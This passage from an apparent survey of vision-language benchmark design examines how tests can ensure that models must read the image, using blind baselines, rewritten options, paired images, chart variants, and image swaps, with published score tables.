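- **Descriptive information** repeats what anyone can see in the diagram: "In triangle ABC, D lies on AB and E lies on AC."
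- **An implicit property** is a relationship that takes more careful looking: "DE is parallel to BC."
- **Essential conditions** are values that the plain diagram doesn't give: "AD = 4, DB = 2 and DE = 6."
- **The question** is "How long is BC?"

Because DE is parallel to BC, triangles ADE and ABC have the same shape. AB is 4 + 2 = 6, so DE is 4/6 of BC, and BC is 9. Annotators made six versions of every problem. The table shows what each version of this problem would contain and the percentage of correct final answers from GPT-4V, a 2023 model, and from ten college students on a sample of 788 problems.

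| Version | Facts in the text | Diagram | GPT-4V | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-dominant | Description, parallel lines, lengths | Plain | 54.7% | 71.2% |
| Text-only | Description, parallel lines, lengths | None | 48.7% | 41.7% |
| Text-lite | Parallel lines, lengths | Plain | 41.4% | 70.9% |
| Vision-intensive | Lengths | Plain | 34.9% | 61.4% |
| Vision-dominant | Parallel lines | Lengths marked | 34.4% | 68.3% |
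| Vision-only | None | Lengths marked, remaining text printed on it | 31.6% | 66.7% |

Deleting the description cost GPT-4V 13 points even though the diagram contained the same facts, while deleting the diagram and keeping the description cost it only six. The students showed the opposite pattern. They barely noticed the missing description and lost 30 points without the diagram. (Zhang and colleagues' text gives GPT-4V's text-only score as 41.1% instead of the 48.7% in their table. With that figure, the two deletions would have cost it about the same.)

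Zhang and colleagues emphasize a more surprising result, that some models scored higher without a diagram. Qwen-VL-Max rose by 5.1 points and InternLM-XComposer2 by 5.6. In these scores, GPT-4V's grades for each reasoning step count for 70% and the final answer for 30%. On final answers alone, both models did worse without the diagram, by 1.8 and 5.8 points. The models may have reasoned more tidily from text, but the diagrams still helped them reach the right answer.

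The versions also differ in how well they work as test items. Anyone who reads "AD = 4, DB = 2" in the text-lite problem can guess that D lies on AB and reconstruct the usual drawing without seeing it. The vision-intensive problem may give too little information, because two lines that look parallel might not be, and the length of BC can't be determined without knowing that they are. This could be why the students lost nearly ten points on that version. They lost fewer than three when the lengths moved into the diagram, which suggests that most of those items remained solvable.

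A designer who wants questions to depend on their diagrams should therefore move the numbers from the text into the diagram. With no lengths in the text, a model can't calculate the answer without reading the diagram, although the options in a multiple-choice version could still give the answer away. This tests a fairly narrow skill, however. To read a "4" printed beside a line, a model has to recognize the text and work out which line it labels, but it doesn't have to judge a length by eye.

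### Rewriting a question until a model can't solve it blind

Moving facts by hand takes skilled annotators, but Burgess and colleagues automated their repairs for MicroVQA, the microscopy benchmark. Twelve biologists had written long, open-ended questions and answers, and the team needed multiple-choice versions. After a language model converted them with a standard prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 91.4% with the images and 88.4% without them. GPT-4o rarely gave good answers to a sample of the original questions, which had no options, so the options probably revealed the answers. The correct options were about twice as long as the distractors, a cue that also appeared in some of the medical benchmarks discussed earlier.

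A better prompt, tuned on 50 questions that an expert had converted by hand, made the lengths nearly equal. The questions were still easy, so the team built a program called RefineBot, which works in a loop:

1. A language model answers the question without the image and explains its reasoning.
2. If the answer is wrong, the loop stops and keeps the question.
3. If the answer is right, the model describes the strategies that it used, such as eliminating an implausible option.
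4. A second call to the model rewrites the question and distractors to defeat every strategy found so far.
5. A third call checks that the question and correct answer still mean the same. If they don't, the attempt fails. Otherwise the loop starts again, for up to five rounds.

One question was about "eye-ball" shaped features in an electron microscope image of a neuron. GPT-4o correctly chose ice contamination, reasoning that ice can form circular shapes. RefineBot changed the description to "distinct, spherical features" and replaced the distractors with others that could look round, such as air bubbles and clumps of protein. The rewrite wasn't entirely successful, because one new distractor was a change during cell division, and neurons don't normally divide.

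After the loop, the biologist who wrote each question checked the result. Scores fell from 81.6% to 52.8% for OpenAI's o1 and from 82.2% to 51.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o had the largest relative drop, at 41%, compared with 35% for o1, but this comparison is slightly unfair because the loop was designed to defeat GPT-4o.

The blind scores fell almost as much as the scores with images, so the questions became harder without depending much more on their pictures.

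| Model | Standard prompt: with image | Without | Final version: with image | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 91.4% | 88.4% | 51.7% | 46.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 88.5% | 82.4% | 51.1% | 47.2% |
| o1 | – | – | 52.8% | 49.2% |

Claude's visual gain rose from 3 points to about 6, and Gemini's fell from about 6 to 4. On the final version, o1 still scored 37.7% when given only the options, compared with 22% for chance.

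Part of the problem is that the loop accepts a question when the models get it wrong, which can happen by bad luck. Burgess and colleagues required wrong answers from two models on two random seeds each, and reran the loop when a question failed. If the text still narrows the options to two, four independent guesses would all be wrong only one time in 16, but the question would have a nearly even chance of passing at least once in ten reruns. If a question never passed, they kept the version from before the loop.

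Burgess and colleagues defend the benchmark by arguing that a blind test gives no information about the half of the questions that models failed. They reviewed 30 of Claude's errors and found that half came from misreading the image. On this view, the images had little effect on the scores because the models of the time were bad at reading microscopy images.

Results from later models give this some support. In Asadi and colleagues' tests, the visual gain was about 18 points for GPT-5.1 and 37 for Gemini-3-Pro, up from under 4 for o1, although refusals may have lowered Gemini-3-Pro's blind score. The rewritten questions had not become easier to answer blind, but these two models still got roughly 44% and 32% of them right that way, well above chance. (Their much lower scores after B-Clean reflect which questions that filter kept.)

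*MicroVQA++* (2025) introduced a training set, and a 4-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on it matched the strongest commercial models on MicroVQA. The model may have learned to interpret microscope images or just how such questions and options are usually written. Testing it without the images would help to distinguish these explanations.

### Giving every option the same form

Rewriting distractors one at a time didn't work well enough for Selch and colleagues either. Their benchmark, PRISMM-Bench, has 384 inconsistencies that reviewers noticed in submissions to an AI conference, such as a figure that defines a quantity differently from the text. In the main task, a model sees the relevant parts of the paper and chooses which of four descriptions is correct. Every item uses the same general question, because questions about a particular figure revealed what was wrong with it.

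Gemini 2.5 Flash still chose correctly 57.6% of the time without seeing any of the paper. Selch and colleagues edited the distractors, with too little effect, then had a language model convert every option into JSON, a format that stores information in labeled fields. For the kiosk, an option in ordinary language might be, "The chart shows that the kiosk sold 400 tubs in September, whereas the text reports 450." An invented equivalent in JSON is:

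`{"evidence": "chart, September: 400 tubs", "claim": "text, September: 450 tubs"}`

Because the distractors have the same fields, the options differ less in length and style. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score without the paper fell to 34.0%. The next table gives results for four other models on the full set. The scores with the paper and ordinary-language options are calculated from the visual reliance ratios that Selch and colleagues report.

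| Model | Without the paper: ordinary language | JSON | With the paper: ordinary language | JSON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 8B | 45.6% | 28.6% | 54.9% | 49.5% |
| InternVL3.5 38B | 52.9% | 26.3% | 63.5% | 54.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 VL 72B | 49.7% | 36.5% | 57.8% | 49.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.2% | 37.8% | 78.2% | 65.9% |

Under the new format, scores for all four models fell by 13 to 27 points without the paper but by only 5 to 12 with it, so seeing the paper made a larger difference. For the larger InternVL model, the gain from seeing the paper rose from about 11 points to 28. Without the paper, Qwen and Gemini still did better than the 25% expected from chance, so some clues must lie in what the options claim and not only in how they are worded.

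JSON may also make the options harder for models to understand. Selch and colleagues checked a fifth of the conversions and found that these kept the original meaning, but a model can still struggle with an unfamiliar format. They noticed that models with step-by-step reasoning turned the JSON back into ordinary language before choosing an answer.

The comparison with people is less certain. The eight researchers scored 27.5% without the paper and 77.5% (31 of 40 correct) with the relevant excerpts, both times with options in ordinary language. Selch and colleagues argue that JSON options put models in a similar position to people, who couldn't exploit the wording. That is reasonable for the condition without the paper. But the researchers never had to read JSON, so their 77.5% isn't a fair standard for models that did.

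Small changes in format can change a score. In *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025), Gemma-3 scored from 30.7% to 36.2% depending only on the style of the option labels and the punctuation around them. A designer comparing two versions of a benchmark should keep these details the same in both.

### Asking for an open answer

Removing the options eliminates every cue they contain and lowers the chance of a lucky guess. Evidence from MicroVQA supports this change, since models that scored over 80% without the images when given options could rarely answer the original questions when the options were removed. Among the ten domains in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, images helped most on DocVQA, which asks for short answers found in documents, and least on MedXpertQA-MM, which is multiple-choice. The two differ in much more than format, so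 this comparison is only suggestive.

With open answers, a model can still exploit the fact that some answers are more common than others. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) reports that models given no images in some cases gave the same answer every time and scored points because that answer was common.

*Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (Singla, Garg and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a question's wording matters when the image stays fixed. The researchers took 540 images, including charts, documents and photographs, from 21 benchmarks and kept one original question for each (the base question). Gemini 2.5 Pro then wrote four new questions about every image. Another language model judged whether each answer matched the reference. The table gives the scores of Qwen3.5-9B, the best-scoring open-weight model, and the share of Gemini's reference answers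 that human reviewers corrected.

| Question | How Gemini wrote it | With image | Without image | Answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Original question | 69.3% | 8.7% | – |
| Question-Guided | Rewrote the original to be harder | 45.7% | 5.4% | 21.9% |
| Subquestion-Guided | Combined several simpler questions | 56.8% | 6.1% | 11.7% |
| Multi-Signal | Combined the original with simpler questions | 58.7% | 8.7% | 11.9% |
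| Vision-Grounded | Saw only the image | 42.0% | 3.9% | 42.8% |

Without images, six open-weight models scored 5% to 9% on the base question, 34 to 61 points lower than with images. The test's sources include AI2D, a set of science diagrams on which other models averaged 66.7% without images when given answer options. Dropping the options probably explains much of the difference. Refusals may explain some of it too, since one source asked whether images were real or fake, and a model that guessed would get about half of those questions right.

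Singla and colleagues' blind test makes it hard to accept their claim that the rewritten questions measure reliance on text. The base questions were already almost impossible to answer without the image, so rewriting could remove little of that reliance. Qwen3.5-9B drops from 69.3% to 42.0% on the questions written from the image alone, most likely because those questions are harder. The visual gain is smaller on them, at 38 points instead of 61.

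In a follow-up experiment, Singla and colleagues did roughly the reverse of MathVerse and added facts from the picture to the text. They gave the models the simpler questions about the same image, together with their answers. Average scores on the two kinds of question built from such simpler questions rose by about 18 points, although the models could already see the image.

Open answers are harder to grade than multiple-choice ones. A program can mark a multiple-choice answer, but free-form answers usually need a person or another model to decide whether two wordings mean the same thing. The grader can then affect the result. In MathVerse, models reached more right answers with diagrams, but scoring their reasoning steps made the diagrams look harmful. Singla and colleagues acknowledge that their matching was too strict for some numerical and spatial answers. Their reviewers also corrected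 more than two-fifths of the Vision-Grounded answers, which shows that reference answers need checking too.

Chart questions can avoid most of this problem if the answer is a single number and the designer sets the acceptable range in advance. For example, if a question asks for the kiosk's sales in May to the nearest 50, the reference answer is 650, and a program can check it without a judge.

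## Changing the picture so that the right answer changes

A model can guess or remember the correct answer to a question, however carefully a designer words it. But if the same question has different correct answers for two images, no single answer based on the text alone can be right for both.

### Scoring two pictures together

Suppose a benchmark asks "Did the kiosk sell more ice cream in July or in August?" about two charts. July is higher in chart A, and August is higher in chart B. A model without the charts receives the same text both times, so it answers "July" with the same probability, p, for each. It is right on chart A with probability p and on chart B with probability 1 − p, so its average accuracy is 50% for any value of p. If its two answers are independent, it gets both right with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 25%.

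| How the model answers | Average over single charts | Both charts right |
|---|---|---|
| "July" every time | 50% | 0% |
| "July" nine times in ten | 50% | 9% |
| By tossing a coin | 50% | 25% |
| By reading the charts correctly | 100% | 100% |

Answering "July" every time would score 100% on a test that had only chart A. Adding chart B would cut the score to 50%, and giving credit only when both answers in a pair are correct would cut it to zero. Under this joint scoring, a model that always follows a strong language prior therefore does worse than one that guesses at random.

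If a question has four options but only two charts, and the designer scores each chart separately, a model that always answers "July" still averages 50%, although chance is 25%. Drawing four charts, each with a different option as the right answer, solves this because any fixed answer is then right on exactly one of them.

*Yin and Yang* (2015) applied this idea to cartoon scenes made from clip art, pairing scenes for which the same yes-or-no question had opposite answers. *Graph-Structured Representations for Visual Question Answering* (2016) used these scenes and pointed out that always giving the most common answer is right for about half of single scenes but never for both scenes in a pair. The model in that study saw one scene at a time, so it couldn't raise its score by using the fact that paired scenes have opposite answers.

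### Finding a second photograph

Clip art is easy to rearrange, but editing a photograph was much harder at the time. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, looked for existing photographs instead. They started from the VQA dataset and showed each question and its answer to a crowd worker, along with the 24 photographs most similar to the original. The worker picked one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. Ten other workers then answered the question for the new photograph, and their most common answer became the reference answer. The result, VQA v2, has about 1.1 million pairings of a question with an image. (VQA-CP, by contrast, rearranged existing questions and added no pictures.)

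For 22% of the questions, the workers found no suitable photograph. Some of these questions were about small objects that the similar photographs didn't contain. Others had answers that hardly ever vary, such as the color of a banana. The method therefore tends to fail on some of the questions with the strongest priors, which need a second picture most. For about 9% of the questions, the new reference answer was the same as the old one.

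Goyal and colleagues explain that a model could still guess answers from the wording of questions even if a dataset had equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers overall. In the original VQA, the answer was "yes" for 98% of questions starting with "Is there a clock" and "no" for 69% of those starting with "Is the man standing". The answer to each question therefore has to change with the picture.

The next table gives scores for a model that received only the questions, a similar model that also received the images, and the winner of a 2016 VQA competition.

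| Model | Original VQA | VQA v2, trained on the original | VQA v2, trained on VQA v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 48.2% | 41.4% | 43.0% |
| Question and image | 54.4% | 47.6% | 51.6% |
| Competition winner | 60.4% | 54.2% | 59.1% |

Goyal and colleagues take the drop from the first column to the second as evidence that the models had relied on language priors. They are probably right, but the first two models both lost about seven points, so the visual gain stayed at 6.2. The visual gain rose only after training on VQA v2, to 7.8 with the same amount of training data as before and to 8.6 with the full training set, which is about twice as large.

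The question-only model still scored 43% because VQA v2 gives credit for each photograph separately, so a model that can't see the photographs can still answer correctly for one in every pair. Missing pairs also raised its score. On yes-or-no questions in the official test set, a question-only model scored 67%, but it would have scored about 50% if all the pairs had been complete.

Scoring whole pairs is more revealing than scoring single photographs. After training on the original data, a third model that saw the images scored 50.3% on single photographs, but it got both photographs right in only 13.5% of pairs and gave the same answer to both in 59.9%. After training on VQA v2, it got both right in 17.7% of pairs and gave the same answer to both in 49.4%.

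### Two pictures and two questions

*NaturalBench* (2024) made joint scoring the main measure and added a second question to each pair of photographs. The same design would work for the kiosk with the questions "Is July the tallest bar?" and "Is August the tallest bar?" The correct answers are "yes" and "no" for chart A, and the reverse for chart B. The table shows what three ways of guessing would score.

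| Measure | What has to be right | Random guessing | "Yes" every time | "Yes" to July, "no" to August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | One answer | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Question accuracy | One question on both images | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Image accuracy | Both questions on one image | 25% | 0% | 50% |
| Group accuracy | All four answers | 6.25% | 0% | 0% |

Under image accuracy, a model that ignores the question earns no credit, because it gives the same answer to both questions about a chart and always gets one wrong. Madaan and colleagues found that many benchmarks allow this shortcut. A blind model can still score on image accuracy, as the last column shows, but neither model earns credit under group accuracy.

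NaturalBench automated most of the work. It searched captioned photographs for pairs in which an image-matching model, CLIP or BLIP-2, matched one photograph with the other's caption. ChatGPT then used both captions to write questions with different answers for the two photographs. Two people answered each question for each photograph, and the question was kept only if they agreed. The English part has 7,600 combinations of image and question, in 1,900 groups of four.

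To look for hidden patterns, the designers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on half of the questions and answers without the images, then tested it on the other half. Its accuracy stayed at chance, whereas the same procedure raised it well above chance on older benchmarks.

Models that see the images also score much lower on groups than on single answers. The last column of the table below is the single-answer accuracy raised to the fourth power, which is the group accuracy we would expect if errors were independent and equally likely on every answer.

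| | Single answers | Groups of four | Expected from independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.5% | 92.1% | 90.4% |
| OpenAI o3 (2025) | 86.1% | 55.1% | 55.0% |
| GPT-4o | 81.6% | 39.6% | 44.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 68.9% | 14.8% | 22.5% |

Ordinary mistakes therefore explain much of the 37-point gap in group accuracy between o3 and people, since all four answers in a group have to be right. LLaVA-1.5's group accuracy is well below its expected figure, which suggests that it often repeated an answer when the image changed. The stronger models may have done so too, because differences in difficulty between groups would normally push group accuracy above the expected figure.

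NaturalBench also adjusted each model's decision threshold so that it had to give different answers to the two images. LLaVA-1.5's question accuracy rose from 38.6% to 86.2%, and GPT-4o's from 65.0% to 94.0%. Forcing different answers raises the chance level from 25% to 50% and relies on knowledge that a person taking the test wouldn't have. But 86.2% is still far above 50%, so LLaVA-1.5's probabilities must have contained information about the images that its ordinary answers didn't reflect.

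### Redrawing a chart with new data

Charts suit this method better than photographs, because a designer who has the data can redraw the chart with other numbers. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Chart-HQA* in which LLaVA-1.5 correctly answered a question about a chart of countries' land areas. The model gave the same answer when they swapped the values for China and the USA, and again when they removed the chart.

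For their own benchmark, they kept the charts and added an assumption to each question, such as supposing that one value doubled. GPT-4o scored 85.7% on the ordinary questions and 62.5% on the altered ones. The altered questions also require an extra step of reasoning, so the drop doesn't measure how much GPT-4o had relied on memory.

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *CHARTOGRAPHER*, change the chart and keep the question. Their method works on published benchmarks whose data files may not be available:

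1. GPT-5.2 looks at the chart and produces two things, a structured record of its data and a Python program that draws it.
2. The program redraws the original chart. GPT-5.2 compares the two pictures and revises its work up to five times. People decide the difficult cases.
3. Another program generates ten new sets of data in the same format, using ten fixed random seeds. It is meant to change rankings or trends, not just add small variations.
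4. A further program calculates the correct answer from each set of data. The question normally stays the same, word for word.

Each question then has 12 charts: the original, the redrawn original and ten variants. Nobody has to label the variants by hand. Jiang and colleagues sampled 462 questions from three benchmarks and kept 440, which cover 321 charts. They dropped charts with extremely dense data and some unusual designs, such as flow diagrams with many crossing paths.

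They report five measures:

- **Original accuracy (OA)** is the score on the original charts.
- **Reconstruction accuracy (RA)** is the score on the redrawn originals, which have the same data.
- **Variant accuracy (VA)** is the average score on the variants.
- **Relative variant change (RVC)** is 100 × (VA − OA) / OA.
- **Conditional variant accuracy (CVA)** is VA for only those questions that the model answered correctly on the original chart.

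The table gives averages for nine proprietary models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Source of the charts | OA | RA | VA | RVC | CVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA (conventional charts) | 91.6% | 92.2% | 88.6% | −3.3% | 92.9% |
| CharXiv (scientific papers) | 59.2% | 65.0% | 61.6% | +3.8% | 72.6% |
| ChartMuseum (varied, often unusual designs) | 56.7% | 57.1% | 44.7% | −20.6% | 57.9% |

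The 20.6% drop is relative to the original accuracy; in absolute terms, accuracy fell by 12 points. On ChartMuseum, seven of the nine models did significantly worse on the variants than on the originals. The small rise on CharXiv isn't statistically reliable.

### What the redrawn originals show

Redrawing a chart can change its fonts, colors and sharpness, and any of these might affect a model. The redrawn originals keep the same data, so they test for that effect. On ChartMuseum, the average score barely changed. The researchers also inspected all 142 ChartMuseum questions with their redrawn charts, found every one answerable, and judged 138 of them about as difficult as before.

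On CharXiv, redrawing the original charts raised the average score from 59.2% to 65.0%, perhaps because the new pictures were sharper or less cluttered. Comparing the variants with the original charts therefore mixes a gain from clearer pictures with any loss from new data. When Jiang and colleagues used the redrawn originals as the baseline, the average change across all 15 models, including six open-weight ones, went from a rise of 1.1% to a fall of 6.1%. The apparent lack of change on CharXiv may thus be two effects that roughly cancel. On ChartMuseum, the baseline hardly mattered, with a fall of 17.1% instead of 18.2%.

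### Success on the original chart

An average can also hide failures, because a model may do better on variants of questions that it originally got wrong. Conditional accuracy avoids this by counting only the variants of questions that the model answered correctly on the original chart. On CharXiv, the proprietary models' total score hardly changed, but their conditional accuracy was only 72.6%.

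Conditional accuracy can fall below 100% without a shortcut, though, because some of the original correct answers were lucky, and a lucky answer usually doesn't recur. If a model had a 70% chance of answering each chart correctly, its conditional accuracy would be about 70% even if it had memorized none of them.

The redrawn originals are a better comparison. The table is calculated from the published results for all 15 models together and covers only questions that a model had answered correctly on the original chart.

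| Source | Correct on the redrawn original | Correct on the variants |
|---|---|---|
| ChartQA | 95% | 90% |
| CharXiv | 83% | 67% |
| ChartMuseum | 78% | 55% |

On ChartMuseum, the models failed 22% of these questions when only the drawing had changed. New data raised the failure rate to 45%. About half of the failures on variants would therefore probably have happened without any change in the data.

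Jiang and colleagues also ran the ChartMuseum test twice more with five GPT models. In the first run, a model solved the original chart but failed at least one variant in 321 cases, and 216 of these recurred in both later runs. This is a lenient measure of recurrence, since the failed variant could differ each time. A model with a 90% chance of answering each variant correctly would miss at least one of ten about 65% of the time. The better evidence is that all five models scored lower on the variants than on the originals in all three runs.

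### Old answers and new mistakes

A model that answered correctly on the original chart can answer a variant correctly, wrongly repeat its original answer (a stale prediction), or give a new wrong answer (a noisy update). On ChartMuseum, the proprietary models answered 57.9% of these variants correctly, repeated the original answer on 9.4% and gave a new wrong answer on 32.7%. The open-weight models repeated the original answer on 15.8%.

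A model that had memorized the published item would tend to repeat the old answer, so new mistakes are poor evidence of memorization. They make up more than three-quarters of the proprietary models' failures. In one example, the peak of a line showing metal prices moves from May to December 2024. The axis has no label for December, and two models noticed the change but misread the date as November, the nearest label.

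A model can also repeat the old answer by chance. Suppose a question asks which of three months had the highest sales, and editing the chart changes the answer from July to August. A model that misreads the new chart can only answer July or September, so about half of its mistakes would repeat the old answer.

Jiang and colleagues looked for further evidence in the models' explanations. For three models, another model scored from 0 to 100 how much the explanation for a variant reused claims about the original chart. Explanations for stale predictions averaged 86 to 89, and those for noisy updates averaged 58 to 66. This is suggestive, but an explanation that leads to the same answer would make many of the same claims anyway. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the pattern is consistent with some memorization, but they can't distinguish memorization from chance, harder variants or misread charts.

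On ChartMuseum, the proprietary models' conditional accuracy was 78.7% for questions answered from text printed on the chart and 46.0% for those answered from the marks. In the published example, every model updated its answer from 47 to 72 when the labels in a chart of parliamentary seats changed. These models can evidently use new evidence when they can read it as words and numbers.

The variants complicate the results in two ways. First, some may be harder than the charts they came from, because the program calculates an exact answer from the data even when two bars look equal in the picture, and the inspection covered only the redrawn originals. Second, some variants keep the original answer despite their random data, and the measures still count them. If July were still the highest month in six of the ten variants of the kiosk chart, always answering "July" would score 60%. A designer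 can avoid both problems by generating more variants than needed, discarding those with close values, and keeping an equal number for each answer.

### Pictures that contradict common expectations

A kiosk chart that peaks in January contradicts the language prior. In *Seeing is Believing*, Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) built the ViSiP-Bench benchmark from 4,500 items of this kind. In one picture, a boy has written 110 as his answer to a sum, but most of the models that Ma and colleagues tested reported 114, the correct answer.

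Claude Opus 4.7 listed 1,200 common expectations and proposed three exceptions to each. Ma and colleagues wanted rare but real scenes, such as a square watermelon, because an impossible scene would also test how a model reasons about impossible things. They looked for photographs first and used image generators when they couldn't find enough.

Their screening addresses a fault in earlier benchmarks of this type, in which models answered over 15% of items correctly without the image. They give three reasons. A model with no strong expectation may guess correctly. The question may be badly worded, either hinting at the answer ("What is unusual about the color of the rose?") or being ambiguous, like asking for the color of a watermelon without specifying the flesh or the rind. Or the model may already expect the strange answer, as Qwen2.5-VL-3B did in expecting dolphins to be pink.

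Two reviewers checked that every new item had a clear picture, relevant options and neutral wording. Because models have different priors, Ma and colleagues also tested each model without the images and left out the items it answered correctly. On the remaining items, they measured accuracy and the prior adherence rate, which is the share of items on which the model gives the same answer with and without the image.

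| Model | Correct blind, out of 4,500 | Accuracy on the rest | Prior adherence rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 39 | 69.9% | 26.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22 | 65.9% | 30.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 119 | 54.9% | 37.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 236 | 28.8% | 63.2% |

About 87% of GPT-5.5's wrong answers repeated its blind answer. On the redrawn ChartMuseum charts, most wrong answers were new rather than repeats of the answer to an earlier chart. The two results aren't directly comparable because they count different kinds of repeats, but they suggest that expectations cause more of the errors when the picture contradicts something widely known.

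In all six open-weight families that Ma and colleagues tested, the largest model adhered to priors much less often than the smallest. The rate fell with each increase in size, except for a near tie between the two largest InternVL3 models. These results conflict with their statement that adherence to priors doesn't improve with model size.

Without the image, GPT-5.5 got fewer than 1% of the items right, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing. The correct option is the surprising one, and annotators were asked to base the three distractors on ordinary expectations. A model that learned to pick the least expected option could therefore do very well without any picture. Brown and colleagues' stress test would probably reveal this weakness in the design, although an ordinary blind test doesn't.

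The picture can give the same hint. One of the generated images shows a boy staring open-mouthed at the square watermelon. A model that detects his surprise, or just that something looks odd, can choose the odd option without identifying the watermelon's shape. Ma and colleagues varied the artistic style so that style alone isn't a clue, but every image in the set shows something unusual.

Pairing solves this problem too. If the same question also came with a picture of a round watermelon, and the boy looked equally surprised in both pictures, neither the options nor his face would reveal the answer. For the kiosk, the designer would mix charts that peak in January with charts that peak in July.

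### Being right every time

Joint scoring can cover repeated attempts as well as different pictures. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 544 easy questions, released in November 2026. Some questions include images and others are text only. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising. The questions form families of four. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, each family has one original question and three variations in wording, objects or layout.

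The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try. When they had to answer every variation in a family correctly on repeated tries, they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest score. All five solved every question in every family at least once in four tries, so their failures came from inconsistency.

Part of the drop comes from the scoring. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, would get all four questions in a family right only about 89% of the time, even with one try at each. Wrong reference answers also lower scores more under joint scoring. If 2% of a benchmark's reference answers were wrong, at random, a perfect model could complete only about 92% of its four-question families.

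Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four tries, so the scores probably understate how reliable models are on easy questions in general. Since a variation may change only the wording, all the questions in a family can have the same answer, so the benchmark measures consistency but doesn't establish that a question needs its image. Inconsistency seems most common in visual perception, which accounted for 73% of the wrong answers and where extra reasoning helped much less than it did on text.

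## Checking that a correct answer came from reading the picture

The final version of the kiosk question is how many tubs the kiosk sold in May. The answer, 650, appears only in the chart, but a model can still get it right without reading the May bar. Suppose the options are 250, 450, 650 and 850. A model that can't read the chart would choose 650 about a quarter of the time. A model that looks at the June bar by mistake and reads 700 would also choose 650, because it is the nearest option.

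Lucky guesses can make up a sizeable share of correct answers. A model that reads 60 of 100 charts correctly and guesses among four options on the other 40 will score about 70%, and about one in seven of its correct answers will be a guess. Misreadings are easier to catch when the answer is a number with a narrow accepted range. *Chartography* (2026), which introduced a benchmark of professional charts, describes a model that followed the correct curve on a growth chart but reported 101.5 cm for a value of about 101.0 cm, an error that answer options spaced 5 cm apart would have hidden.

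A designer can get stronger evidence that a model read the picture by changing the part that holds the answer, asking about the details needed to answer the question, or checking the facts the model gives to support its answer.

### Hiding part of a figure

Oamen, Osei and colleagues (2026), in *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?*, tested models on SciFigBench, a set of 250 bar, line and pie charts from scientific papers. They blurred one piece of text in a chart, such as a category name or a value, and asked a question that depended on that text without mentioning the blur. In 228 cases, the rest of the chart didn't reveal the missing text, so a careful reader would say it was illegible. In another 215, a reader could work out the text, for example from the scale of the axis.

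When the text was unrecoverable, GPT-5.2 gave a specific answer 96% of the time and acknowledged a problem only 8% of the time (a reply can do both). In one chart, it read a blurred "Academic Funding" label as "Customer Support", a category that wasn't in the chart. Gemini 3.1 Pro acknowledged a problem in 71% of cases, and none of the other six models did so in more than 19%. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had similar scores on ordinary questions about the intact charts (78.4% and 81.0%), so those scores gave little indication of this difference.

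A model that readily gives specific answers about unrecoverable text may also guess when it can't read a small label in an ordinary benchmark item, and some of its guesses will be right. Between 5% and 14% of the eight models' specific answers about unrecoverable text were correct, depending on the model. The models may have guessed these answers from the subject of the chart or memorized the published paper.

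The designer has to choose carefully what to hide. If the "September" label on the kiosk chart is blurred, a model can infer it from August and October, and a correct answer is still good evidence that it read the chart. Covering the May bar removes the answer itself, so a model that still says 650 either guessed or found it somewhere else. In SciFigBench, models answered correctly about recoverable text between 14% and 66% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, and GPT-5.2 scored 59%.

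Checking only whether the answer changes can also miss smaller effects of the picture. In experiments on photographs, *Seeing without Looking* replaced the object that a yes-or-no question asked about with a different object. The average probability of "yes" fell from 93% to 60%, so the object clearly mattered. But "yes" was still more likely than "no" in more than half of the cases, so many of the final answers would have stayed the same. Detecting this effect requires access to the model's probabilities.

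### Swapping the whole image

Hiding works best when the evidence is all in one place, but in medical scans it is often spread out. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) compared hiding with swapping. They tested eight open-weight systems on 2,548 yes-or-no questions, such as whether an X-ray shows pulmonary edema. Five received the X-ray and the question, two received only the question, and one, a simple classifier, received only the X-ray.

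For the swaps, they replaced the X-ray with one from another patient. If the new X-ray has the same correct answer, the model should keep its answer. If the new one has the opposite correct answer, the model should change it. Their measure counts only questions that the model originally answered correctly:

Swap difference = % changed by an opposite-answer X-ray − % changed by a same-answer X-ray

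A perfect reader would score 100, and a model that ignores X-rays would score 0, whichever answer it prefers.

| System | Score on all questions | Changed by same-answer X-ray | Changed by opposite-answer X-ray | Swap difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 68.8% | 22.3% | 53.6% | 30.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.0% | 25.7% | 48.4% | 22.7 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 58.2% | 23.9% | 53.5% | 29.6 |
| MedGemma-27B, question only | 55.3% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
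| LLaVA-Med-7B | 47.9% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 46.6% | 13.6% | 15.0% | 1.4 |

(Gemma's difference comes from slightly fewer questions than its other figures.)

LLaVA-Med-7B answered "yes" to everything. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed its answers about as often when it should have kept them as when it should have changed them. Both scored lower than MedGemma-27B, which received no X-rays. On the 452 questions where the correct answer was always "yes", MedGemma-27B scored 91.8%, more than any of the three models that used the X-rays.

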